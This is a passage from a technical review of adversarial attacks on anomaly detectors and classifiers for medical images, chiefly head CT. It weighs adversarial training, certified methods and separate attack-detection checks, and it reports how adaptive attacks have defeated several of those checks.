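One conclusion does hold whatever shape the scores take. Let m be the share of attacked abnormal scans that a clinic misses, and g the share of attacked normal scans that it flags. Whenever an abnormal scan stays above the threshold and a normal scan stays below it, the detector has ranked that pair correctly. Pairs of this kind make up (1 − m)(1 − g) of the total, so

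(1 − m)(1 − g) ≤ attacked AUROC.

With PatchCore at 1.5%, the clinic would miss at least 88% of attacked bleeds, flag at least 88% of attacked normal scans, or both, whatever threshold it chose. With GLAD at 14.2%, the figure is 62%. These results support the claim that the detectors fail under attack, but they do not show whether the detectors fail by missing bleeds or by raising false alarms.

When Lo and colleagues tested handwritten digits, hiding attacks alone lowered the detector's AUROC by only 2.5 points, a small part of the total loss. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the model above, hiding attacks would have raised the share of missed anomalies from about 18% to about 29% at a 5% false-alarm threshold, a serious loss of sensitivity but far from total failure. Head CT detectors may behave quite differently, and the published AUROCs are not enough to determine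 whether they do.

Counting the bleeds that an attack hides from a detector would settle whether the detector is unsafe for screening. *RODEO* (Mirzaei et al.) includes a threshold in its mathematical description of a detector, but it reports AUROCs rather than error rates, so it doesn't provide that count. Head-CT would also be a poor dataset for this test because it has only 100 normal slices. The detector needs some of them for training, so fewer than five images would determine where a 5% false-alarm threshold lies.

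In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), PGD and a closely related attack changed supervised classifiers' predictions for 93–100% of the chest X-rays, brain MRIs and retinal photographs that the classifiers had originally got right. The attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) cut the accuracy of three medical classifiers to 0%. These results make it plausible that an attacker with full access to an anomaly detector could hide most bleeds from it, but the evidence is indirect because none of these classifiers was an anomaly detector.

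### Full access, whole scans and real products

All the results so far assume an attacker who knows the detector's internal parameters. An attacker without that knowledge may do far less damage. In the *RODEO* experiments, a black-box attack lowered PatchCore's Head-CT AUROC from 98.5% to 80.7%, apparently at the same budget of 2/255. A drop of almost 18 points would still concern hospitals, but the detector continued to score the abnormal scan higher in most pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan.

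In the tests, the attacker also alters every image, but a real attacker might target only one patient. In the bell-curve model, hiding 1% of the abnormal scans would lower the overall AUROC only from 98.3% to 97.8%, a change that a hospital could easily mistake for chance. The software would still have a 95% chance of missing the abnormality in each altered scan. A study that attacks every image therefore exaggerates the likely effect on a hospital's overall figures, but not necessarily the danger to a targeted patient.

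A larger gap is that no one appears to have published an attack on an anomaly detector that reads full 3D head CTs. There also appear to be no public attack tests of cleared head CT products, but manufacturers may keep such tests private.

The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) describes attacks on networks that outline structures in 3D medical scans, so using 3D data does not by itself prevent attacks. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) covers CT, but its scans are of a phantom, a test object used in place of a patient. The network had to detect and locate faint objects in the phantom, which is somewhat like finding an early stroke. The more effective of two types of white-box attack succeeded close to 50% of the time, compared with 93–100% for X-rays, MRIs and retinal photographs.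 This much lower rate is a reason not to assume that attacks on CT software always work.

The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of whether a whole scan would be harder to attack than a single slice. Suppose a scan has 30 slices, five of which show a bleed, the slice scores vary independently, and the detector flags the scan if any slice exceeds the threshold. To keep false alarms at 5% of normal scans, the clinic would have to raise the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.93. The detector would then miss only about 2% of scans with a bleed, because any one of the five slices could trigger the flag.

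A hiding attack that lowered the score of each bleed slice by 3 would cancel that advantage. All 30 slices would score like normal ones, and the clinic would miss 95% of the scans, the same share as with single slices. However, the attacker would have to succeed on all five slices that show the bleed, because the software would still flag the scan if even one stayed above the threshold. Real slices are likely to differ in how far an attack can shift their scores.

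## The view that detectors can be trained to withstand attacks

Researchers who build robust detectors accept that ordinary detectors fail under attack, but they attribute this to how those detectors are trained. They argue that if training includes attacked images, a network can learn an anomaly score that small pixel changes barely affect. Their best result on the Head-CT images is an AUROC of 90.4% under an attack that left every ordinary detector in the same test below 15%.

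For head CT, the case that detectors can be trained to withstand attacks rests mainly on three methods: ZARND, RODEO and PatchGuard. They come from the same three papers that documented the failures of ordinary detectors.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small after an attacker has done the worst possible to every image:

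min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, y is the correct label of image x, and ℓ is the error on that image. The attacker tries to maximize the error (the inner problem), while the developer trains the network to minimize that maximum (the outer problem). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with PGD. RODEO and PatchGuard both use ten PGD steps per image, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

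Training a detector to withstand attacks requires recomputing the attacks as the network changes. In the phantom CT study, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, retraining on attacked images computed in advance did not help. When the team computed new attacks during training, the success rate of the more refined attack fell from 52% to 7%.

That team had labelled images both with and without an object to find, but the developer of an anomaly detector has only normal scans. On normal scans alone, a network can solve the min-max problem by giving every image the same low anomaly score. Such a network makes no errors on normal scans, attacked or not, but it is useless because it misses every bleed.

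Developers therefore combine adversarial training with outlier exposure, in which the detector also trains on stand-in abnormal images. The detector then learns to separate two groups of images, and developers can attack images from both during training. Whether this works depends heavily on which stand-ins they choose.

### Why the stand-ins must be close to normal

In the RODEO paper, Mirzaei and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which normal images, real anomalies and stand-ins each form a bell-shaped cloud around a different point. The most robust classifier has its boundary halfway between the normal images and the stand-ins, because its training data contain no real anomalies.

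Suppose all three clouds lie along one line with a standard deviation of 1. Normal images are centred on 0, real anomalies on 4, and an attacker can move any image by 0.5. The paper's formula then gives these error rates:

| Centre of the stand-ins | Boundary | Attacked anomalies missed | Attacked normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 69% | 0.02% |

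If the stand-ins for anomalies used in training look nothing like normal scans, they are easy to separate, so the detector learns a boundary too far from the normal scans and classifies real anomalies as normal. Almost all the resulting errors are missed anomalies, the same error an attacker tries to cause when hiding an anomaly.

The stand-ins must also be varied. If they all differ from normal in one direction, the classifier learns a boundary only on that side. A detector trained only on bright stand-ins might flag fresh blood but miss an early stroke, which darkens the tissue. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, when the images form very tight clusters, the worst-case error is 50% with stand-ins on one side and zero with stand-ins spread evenly around the normal images.

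### ZARND: features from a robust photograph classifier

ZARND (zero-shot adversarially robust novelty detection) does not need stand-ins because its robustness comes from another task. Developers can adversarially train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without inventing examples. Mirzaei and colleagues used such a classifier, a ResNet-18, on scans without further training. They removed its final classification layer and stored the features of every normal scan. As in other nearest-neighbour detectors, they then compared each new scan's features with the closest stored ones. The anomaly score is the sum of the k smallest distances.

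Robust features should help because they limit how much a perturbation can change the score. If a perturbation moves a scan's features by a distance r, the scan's distance from any stored scan changes by at most r, so the score changes by at most k × r. Adversarial training aims to keep r small. But that training used only photographs, so whether r also stays small on head CT has to be tested experimentally.

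On Head-CT, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, ZARND had an AUROC of 89.0% on clean images, 80.1% under PGD and 75.6% under AutoAttack. The same nearest-neighbour score on features from an ordinary ImageNet network had an AUROC of 90.9% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Only the features differed, which is strong evidence that they made ZARND more robust.

When the team based the anomaly score on a statistical model of the normal features instead of the nearest-neighbour distance, the figure fell to 75.6% on clean images and to 66.7% on attacked ones.

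### RODEO: generated outliers

RODEO makes its stand-ins by turning normal scans into slightly abnormal ones. It needs only a name for the normal class.

The first stage produces descriptions of things that are close to normal but different. A language model finds the 1,000 words nearest in meaning to the class name, and a filter removes any that mean nearly the same as the name itself. RODEO then adds 14 fixed phrases that describe damage to the object, such as "with a crack", "with a scratch" or "torn".

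The second stage makes the images with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise step by step. RODEO starts from a normal scan with a random amount of noise added, rather than from pure noise, so the result keeps much of the original anatomy. At every step, an image-text model scores how well the image fits one of the descriptions, and the gradient of that score steers the image towards a better fit. A final filter discards images that still match the name of the normal class too closely.

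The developers then train a ResNet-18 adversarially to distinguish normal scans from the generated outliers, and use its output for the outlier class as the anomaly score.

RODEO had an AUROC of 87.3% on clean Head-CT images and 68.6% under PGD at 2/255. AutoAttack and a newer attack that adapts its effort to each model lowered the result only slightly further, to 68.4% and 68.1%. The team also replaced parts of the method to find out which of them mattered:

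| Training on Head-CT | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RODEO's outliers, with adversarial training | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| RODEO's outliers, without adversarial training | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Scans blended with ImageNet photographs, with adversarial training | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, with adversarial training | 61.8% | 1.3% |
| Random noise, with adversarial training | 59.0% | 0.5% |

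Both ingredients are necessary. The failure of ImageNet photographs also fits the theory well, because a photograph of a dog is very different from a head CT. When the normal images were small colour photographs, ImageNet stand-ins did almost as well under attack as generated ones (69.3% against 70.2%).

Training on synthetic anomalies that closely resemble normal images does not always work. On photographs of factory parts, RODEO scored only 61.5% on clean images and 14.9% under attack, even though the phrases it uses to describe damage seem better suited to broken parts than to brain scans.

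### PatchGuard: artificial lesions and broad attention

PatchGuard trains a network to locate abnormal regions in an image, which requires artificial anomalies with known outlines. Nafez and colleagues create these by damaging part of a normal image. To choose the part, they use a classifier of ordinary photographs and map the regions that most influence its output, both for the image and for several slightly altered copies. They then multiply the maps to keep the regions that are influential in all of them, which they take to be the object rather than the background.

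The software picks a random point in that area and draws a rectangle around it. Each side measures between 5% and 30% of the image's width or height, and the rectangle can be tilted by up to 45 degrees. The software then distorts the pixels inside the rectangle with strong changes such as warping or heavy noise. The rectangle also serves as the mask, which marks the abnormal pixels.

The detector is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches (256 here) and describes each patch using information from the others. Attention weights, which add up to 1 for each patch, set how much each of the others contributes. Nafez and colleagues found that images were harder to attack when attention was spread widely. This is probably because a patch's description changes completely if it draws on only one or two other patches and an attacker alters those, but changes less if it averages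 over many.

They therefore add a penalty on narrow attention to the training error:

R = 1 / (sum of all attention weights no larger than 1/256)

If each patch relies on only a few others, the remaining weights are close to zero, so their sum is tiny and R is large. R falls as the weights become more even. Training minimises the network's error on the patches plus R, while PGD is used to increase the same total.

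PatchGuard had the best results of the three on Head-CT, with an AUROC of 97.3% on clean images and 90.4% under PGD at 8/255. Its maps of abnormal regions also held up, falling from 93.6% to 89.3%. The tests of its components used BraTS2021, the MRI tumour set:

| Version of PatchGuard, at 8/255 | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.3% | 81.0% |
| Without the attention penalty | 95.2% | 72.0% |
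| Pasted patches instead of distorted regions | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-50 instead of a transformer | 86.0% | 23.5% |
| Without adversarial training | 97.1% | 10.7% |

The penalty improves performance by 9 points under attack and reduces it by about 1 point on clean images, which is a good trade-off. Making the penalty five times as strong worsened both results.

The ResNet-50 result probably exaggerates the advantage of transformers, because in that version the network scored each patch without using the surrounding brain. RODEO also uses a ResNet but processes the whole image, and in Nafez's own tests it kept 64.7% on the same set at the same attack budget.

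### What happened when one team retested the others

Nafez and colleagues also tested ZARND and RODEO on Head-CT with the larger budget. Both did worse than in their original papers, ZARND far worse and RODEO only somewhat.

| Detector | Tested by | Budget (ε) | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZARND | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| ZARND | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 64.3% | 9.7% |
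| RODEO | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| RODEO | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| PatchGuard | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 97.3% | 90.4% |

Some loss under attack is expected, because training a network to resist small changes does not necessarily make it resist changes four times as large. Nafez's team saw a similar failure when it gave PatchCore features from an adversarially trained network. On BraTS2021, the modified PatchCore reached 88.6% on clean images but only 16.1% under attack. Features taken from another network may not be robust enough to withstand the larger changes.

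The budget cannot explain why ZARND also lost almost 25 points on clean images, which contain no perturbation. A difference in averaging cannot alone explain the loss either. Mirzaei's team describes averaging two experiments, one with healthy brains as the normal class and one with bleeds, while Nafez's team may have run only the first. But if healthy brains alone gave 64.3%, the other experiment would have needed an AUROC of 113.7%, above the maximum of 100%, to bring the average to 89.0%. The retest must have changed something else, such as the network, the image preparation or the division of the data. Until somebody identifies the change, neither pair of figures is a reliable guide to how ZARND performs on head CT.

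The RODEO comparison has a smaller ambiguity. The paper's text gives the Head-CT budget as 2/255, but the caption of a later table gives 8/255 for the same figures. If the caption is right, the two teams' results differ by 7.6 points at the same budget.

Retests by the developers of a competing method deserve some caution, because developers know how to tune their own detector and have little reason to spend as long on a rival. The three papers share an author, so the retest is not an outside check on ZARND or RODEO, though the team also had good access to people who knew those methods.

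In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk independently tested PatchGuard on three sets of industrial product photographs. Under attack at 8/255, they obtained AUROCs of 68.3%, 75.8% and 70.6%, compared with 71.1%, 74.3% and 68.6% in the original paper. These results are close, although their attack used 20 steps and the original used 1,000. There appears to be no independent test of PatchGuard on head CT.

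### Did the attack on PatchGuard aim at the right target?

Nafez and colleagues ran several stronger attacks on BraTS2021, and the most effective one lowered PatchGuard's score from 81.0% to 80.3%. They do not report results for these attacks on Head-CT.

A more basic doubt concerns the attack's goal. Nafez and colleagues argue that their attack on the map, which reverses every patch, is also the best attack on the score for the whole image.

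The argument works for a healthy scan, because raising the patch scores raises the overall score, but not for a scan with a bleed, because healthy patches that come to look abnormal can keep the whole scan flagged.

PatchGuard's results on industrial images suggest that the attacks used to test it were poorly aimed. Under attack, its AUROC rose from 71.8% to 79.6% for photographs of capsules, and it rose slightly for screws and one other product. A well-aimed attack should never help the detector, because the attacker could always leave the image alone. Nafez and colleagues state that PatchGuard also withstands attacks aimed purely at detection, but they give no figures for them. The 90.4% on Head-CT may therefore be too high, and the obvious way to check is a test in which the attacker only lowers the scores of scans that show bleeds.

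Taken at face value, an AUROC of 90.4% under attack is much better than an undefended detector's, but it is still well short of safe because many bleeds could be missed. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, a detector with an AUROC of 97.3% on clean scans misses about 14% of abnormal scans when the clinic accepts false alarms on 5% of normal ones. An attack that lowers the AUROC to 90.4% could raise that share to 42% if its whole effect were to hide abnormalities, or to 26% if half of it were.

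### The price on ordinary scans

Most scans a hospital's software receives will not have been attacked, so accuracy on clean images matters in routine use. Mirzaei and colleagues list RODEO's lower accuracy on clean images as a limitation. On Head-CT, adversarial training lowered it by almost 9 points.

Under the bell-curve model, with false alarms on 5% of normal scans, lowering the AUROC from 96.1% to 87.3% would raise the share of missed bleeds from about 20% to about 51%, which is a large clinical difference. In the best case for the defence, an attack would always hide a bleed from the undefended version and never hide an additional one from the robust version. Even then, the robust version would miss more bleeds overall unless attackers had altered at least 39% of the scans that show one, which is far more than any hospital faces.

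The trade-off is better for PatchGuard. On BraTS2021, adversarial training lowered its clean AUROC from 97.1% to 94.3%. By the same calculation, the break-even attack rate is about 15%, which is still implausible. A hospital might accept the trade-off anyway to protect a few likely targets, but it could not justify that choice by the total number of missed bleeds.

How much performance a robust detector loses on unattacked images varies widely between methods and types of image. When Mirzaei and colleagues switched from ordinary to robust features, performance fell by only 1.9 points on Head-CT, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small set, but by 20 points on chest X-rays for COVID-19. PatchGuard scored higher on unattacked Head-CT images than every undefended detector in the same tests.

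A likely cause of the loss is that fragile patterns can be informative, so a model that learns to ignore them is harder to fool but has less information. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studied supervised classifiers on five sets of small medical images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy averaged over the classes fell to 0% for models that relied on fragile patterns but stayed between 57% and 74% for adversarially trained models.

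Adversarial training does not always cause this loss. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, it did not measurably reduce the model's ability to find faint objects in the phantom. It also made the simpler one-step attack almost useless at budgets up to 0.01, slightly more than 2/255. At a budget of 0.1, that attack still succeeded about 60% of the time. The task was much easier than screening brain scans, since the phantom contained only cylinders of known sizes and the team had 30,000 images.

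### Do artificial lesions resemble bleeds?

The synthetic anomalies used for head CT are crude. None of RODEO's 14 damage phrases mentions blood, swelling or a stroke, and "a photo of a torn head CT" describes none of them well. PatchGuard's distorted rectangles have straight edges and don't follow the anatomy. Real bleeds are usually brighter than the brain around them, and their shape depends on where the blood collects. A subdural bleed, for example, often forms a thin crescent along the inside of the skull.

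The stand-ins can work without looking real, however, as long as they place the boundary close enough to normal scans that real bleeds fall outside it. The Head-CT results are direct evidence that they can do this, because the bleeds in the test images were real and PatchGuard still separated them from normal slices. If the network had learned only to recognise rectangles from the stand-ins, it should have done much worse.

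The Head-CT labels do not record the type of bleed, so we do not know which types the detectors find. A detector could find every large bleed and miss the thin, crescent-shaped ones without anybody noticing. Kascenas's experiment, in which a network trained on shuffled pixels missed uniform circles, shows that such gaps occur. An attacker would presumably choose the type of bleed that the detector misses most often.

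PatchGuard also depends on a classifier trained on photographs to decide where to place its artificial lesions. Nafez and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's biases carry over and that it is not guaranteed to find the right regions. On a head CT, it might select the skull, the most conspicuous structure, instead of the brain. Developers could easily check how many artificial lesions fall inside the brain, and could replace the classifier with software that outlines the brain.

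### Other recent methods

In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) use neither outside images nor image generators. Their method, COBRA, applies at least two strong changes to a normal image, such as scrambling it like a jigsaw or blurring it heavily. If the result still looks plausible according to a statistical model of normal images, the software discards it and tries again.

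COBRA also changes the goal of training. Contrastive learning, a common approach, pushes the features of all different images apart, which needlessly separates normal images from one another. COBRA gives extra weight to separating each normal image from its own distorted version, which widens the gap between normal and distorted images. The tests included photographs of skin lesions, although the paper's title refers to industrial anomaly detection.

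Khan and Krawczyk developed a defence for detectors that have only a handful of normal images, where adversarial training of a large network is impractical. They keep an existing network, DINOv2, unchanged and store the features of between one and eight normal images. Two additions provide the defence:

- PatchShift moves the image by up to seven pixels in several random ways, scores every version and takes the median. A perturbation works best when it lines up with the network's grid of patches, and the shifts disturb that alignment.
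- FeaturePurifier is a small network that learns to turn the features of attacked or noisy images back into those of clean ones. It needs only the few normal images for training.

With four normal images per product, the defence raised the AUROC under attack at 8/255 from 25.8% to 76.2% on MVTec-AD, a set of images of factory products, and left the clean result almost unchanged. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of both additions, lowered the attacked AUROC to 67.1%. On two other industrial sets, the AUROC under the adaptive attack was 62.5% and 55.4%, and the second figure is not far above guessing.

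None of the images were medical. The approach would suit hospitals that have few scans of a particular kind, but healthy brains vary far more than industrial parts do, and eight healthy scans could hardly represent the normal range. The results on industrial parts therefore give no reason to expect similar ones on head CT.

Khan and Krawczyk found that nearest-neighbour scores, which ZARND also uses, give an attacker noisy gradients because the nearest stored image keeps changing during the attack. They trained a small network to imitate the score and attacked that instead. Mirzaei's team attacked ZARND's score directly, so attacking a substitute network might weaken ZARND more than they measured. Their direct attack was still effective against the version with ordinary features, which it reduced to 0.0%.

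### Guarantees

Adversarial training does not prove that a detector is robust, because a detector that withstands the attacks tested may still fail against a better one. Certified methods prove that no perturbation below a given size can change a result. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes randomized smoothing as the strongest of these methods.

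*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains how it works. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that answer, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. In practice the software estimates a cautious lower limit for p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

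*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applied smoothing to an anomaly detector. On one set of industrial images, the smoothed detector had a certified AUROC of 98.2% against any perturbation of length 0.2 or less.

That limit is very small by the standards of the head CT attacks. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 2/255 produces a perturbation of length

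(2/255) × √50,176 ≈ 1.76,

almost nine times as long. Spread evenly over such an image, a length of 0.2 allows each pixel to change by less than a quarter of a grey level.

The industrial study points out that a larger guarantee needs more noise, which can hide the abnormality. To certify a length of 1.76 when 99.99% of noisy copies agree, σ would have to be about 0.47. In the 80 HU brain window, that is a standard deviation of about 38 HU, roughly the difference between fresh blood and brain tissue. A network could average out some of the noise across a large bleed, but a small one would probably disappear. Smoothing is also slow because the software has to analyse many copies of every slice, and a head CT contains dozens of slices.

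Another approach is to design the detector so that a perturbation can only change its score by a limited amount. OCSDF, which Mirzaei and colleagues tested, learns a score that can never change by more than the length of the perturbation. This guarantee is only useful if the scores of normal and abnormal scans are further apart than an attacker can move them. On Head-CT they evidently were not, because OCSDF had an AUROC of 62.4% on clean images and 13.0% under attack at 2/255. No one appears to have published a certified detector for head CT that is also accurate enough for screening.

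## The view that a separate check can catch attacked scans

Adversarial training can make a detector less accurate on ordinary scans, which are nearly all the scans a hospital handles. Some researchers would therefore leave the screening model unchanged and add a second program that looks for signs of attack before anyone relies on the result. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach in software that predicts blood glucose, sepsis or death from patient measurements, because a separate check does not change how the model handles genuine data. A hospital might also add a check to a product it cannot retrain, although many checks need access to the model's internal features, which may be available only to the manufacturer.

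In tests on medical images, such checks have caught nearly every standard attack. They have done far worse against attackers who planned for them.

### Looking for unusual features

A perturbation that is invisible in the image can still change a network's internal features a great deal. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, explain why for a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. Its last layer multiplies each feature zᵢ by a weight for each class, wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁, and adds up the results. If an attacker wants the answer "class 1", the gradient of the error with respect to that feature is

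(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁),

where p₁ is the probability the classifier currently gives to class 1. The first factor is always positive and the second never changes, so every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction. After many steps the features lie far from those of any genuine image.

A check can measure this in several ways. Kernel density compares the new image's features z with those of stored clean images of the same class:

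KD(x) = average over stored images x′ of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

A low value means that few clean images have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from their average across clean images, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Both methods detect anomalies in a classifier's features rather than in the scan itself.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) were the first to study such checks on medical images, in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They used four attacks on classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, the three strongest attacks cut accuracy to below 1%. A simple check trained on the classifier's features distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC above 98% in every test, and a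 check based on kernel density scored above 99%. A third check, based on distances to neighbouring images, scored as low as 64.8% against the one-step attack on skin images.

Ma and colleagues found that checks trained on one kind of attack also recognised the other three almost perfectly, but they used the same underlying images for training and testing, which weakens the result. They also warned that future attacks might concentrate on the diseased part of an image and fool both the classifier and the check.

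### Training a classifier to recognise attacks

Developers can also attack their own images and train a network to distinguish the attacked images from the originals. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared five such checks on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. The attacked models were supervised classifiers for detecting cancer.

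With ε = 0.004, about one grey level, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy on CT from 75.4% to 25.6%. The classifier had misclassified 24.6% of the clean images, so the attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. The mammogram and MRI results fit the same pattern.

The best check on CT, a ResNet, was 100% accurate on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. It was also 100% accurate on mammograms, but only 90.0% accurate on MRI. On an equal mix, 90.0% accuracy means that the share of attacked images missed and the share of clean images wrongly flagged add up to 20%. The study does not report these two shares separately, and a hospital would need to know them because almost all its scans are clean.

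Joel and colleagues trained the checks on one iterative attack and tested them on that attack, on the very similar PGD, and on a one-step attack. The ResNet's accuracy on MRI was only 73.3% against the one-step attack. Smaller perturbations were harder to catch, but they also did less damage.

The team then compared the check with adversarial training by measuring the classifier's accuracy on a mix of clean and attacked images:

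| Images | No defence | Separate check | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Neither approach was better overall. The comparison somewhat favours the check, because the team excluded correctly flagged images from the calculation, but a hospital would still need someone to read those scans.

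### Adding noise and comparing predictions

Another kind of check needs no training. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed that adversarial perturbations fit one image so closely that random noise partly undoes their effect. If a little noise moves the prediction strongly towards another class, the image has probably been attacked.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, by Tristan Malatyński and Joanna Jaworek-Korjakowska, applies a similar idea to chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. The check adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the intensity range, repeats this eight times and takes the median change in the prediction. It flags the image if the change exceeds

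θ = 2 × (standard deviation of the changes for clean images).

On average, the check caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones across three networks, three sets of images and four attacks. The weakest result was 81.7%, for a one-step attack on retinal photographs.

The researchers discarded images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack, as well as attacks that had failed. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they do no harm. A more serious limitation is that each attack stopped as soon as the classification changed. At that point the scores for the old and new classes are often close, so a little noise can easily reverse the change. An attacker with some of the budget left could continue past that point.

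### When the attacker expects a check

All three studies used attacks designed to fool only the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack, built with full knowledge of the defence, as a necessary part of proposing any new defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting attacks.

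In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) ran adaptive attacks against five defences for medical images. Two of them, MGM and GMM, check a classifier's features, although GMM also uses adversarial training. The other three are meant to make the classifier harder to fool. The table gives the accuracy of each defended system on attacked images.

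| Defence | Images | Original attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM: check on features | Chest X-rays | 90.4% | 4% |
| GMM: check and adversarial training | Chest X-rays | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM: check and adversarial training | Retinal scans | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Ensemble: average of several classifiers | CT slices of lung nodules | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser: built-in noise removal | Chest X-rays | 43.2% | 3% |
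| RBF: extra layers that resist small changes | Chest X-rays | 50% | 22.9% |

MGM was easy to break. It fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of clean images and flags any image whose features lie far from the centre. Its exact formula made the attack unstable, so Levy and colleagues replaced it with the squared distance to the centre, ‖z − μ‖², and looked for a perturbation that fooled the classifier while keeping this distance small. MGM's AUROC for detecting attacks fell from 96.9% to 0%.

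GMM held up better, perhaps because of its adversarial training, but no hospital could rely on a system that is right about one attacked scan in five. The team had to rebuild the defences from their publications. It used different networks for Ensemble and RBF, which makes those two results less certain but does not affect the results for MGM or GMM. The team concludes that hospitals should focus on securing the PACS and using digital signatures, which reveal whether a file has changed. It also urges researchers to attack their own defences before publishing them.

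An attacker does not need to know which check is in use. Yao and colleagues modelled the features of clean images in every layer of a classifier and added a term to the attack that kept the altered image's features within the normal range. They tested the attack on 1,486 brain CT volumes from one hospital, using a 3D classifier that identified the cause of a bleed, such as an aneurysm or high blood pressure. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but nothing about the check, and could change each voxel by at most 1/256.

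All five checks the team tried on these scans had an AUROC of 100% against ordinary attacks. Attacks with the extra term still changed the diagnosis every time, and they lowered the AUROC to between 51% and 62% for kernel density, depending on the attack, and to 0% for the Mahalanobis distance. The most resistant check, a trained classifier, caught between 35% and 54% of these attacks when allowed to flag 10% of clean scans.

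An AUROC of 0% means that the attacked scans looked more typical than the genuine ones. A check could flag suspiciously typical scans as well as unusual ones, but an attacker could then aim for an average distance from the centre.

These are the most relevant results for head CT, because the classifier took volumes as input and the scans came from patients with bleeds. But its task was to classify the cause of a known bleed, which is different from screening.

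There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that checking for attacks is an easy way out. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a check that works against all perturbations up to size ε could be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose that a classifier and its check handle every perturbation up to ε, so that any altered version of a scan is either flagged or diagnosed correctly, and that the original scan passes with a correct diagnosis.
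2. Take a scan that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2, and search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the check passes. At least one exists, because the original scan is among them.
3. Any image that the search finds lies within ε of the original, so its diagnosis must be correct.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but it shows that a claim of reliable detection also implies a robust classifier. Tramèr examined 14 published checks and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time.

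### Can an attack survive the noise?

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska conclude that their method benefits from "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". They argue that noise destroys information, so it is hard to build a perturbation that survives it. They did not try to build one, so they have not answered Levy and colleagues.

Noise does not actually remove a perturbation. In the weighted-sum score used earlier to explain why small changes add up, an attacked and noisy image scores

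w·(x + δ + η) = w·x + w·δ + w·η,

where η is the noise. The attack's contribution, w·δ, is exactly the same as before, and the noise term averages out to zero. A noise check can therefore work only where the network's response curves, and an attacker can look for perturbations in regions where it curves less.

This has already happened to a closely related check. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99% of attacks on small colour photographs with 1% false alarms, and wrote that even an attacker who knew about the check could not evade it. Within months, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (*Are Odds Really Odd?*, 2019) reduced detection to 2.2% or less, even when the check was allowed 5% false alarms. They recorded the classifier's average outputs for genuine images of the target class, with and without noise, then computed perturbations that reproduced both. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues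 (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) also broke the check, along with 12 other defences. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite none of these three papers.

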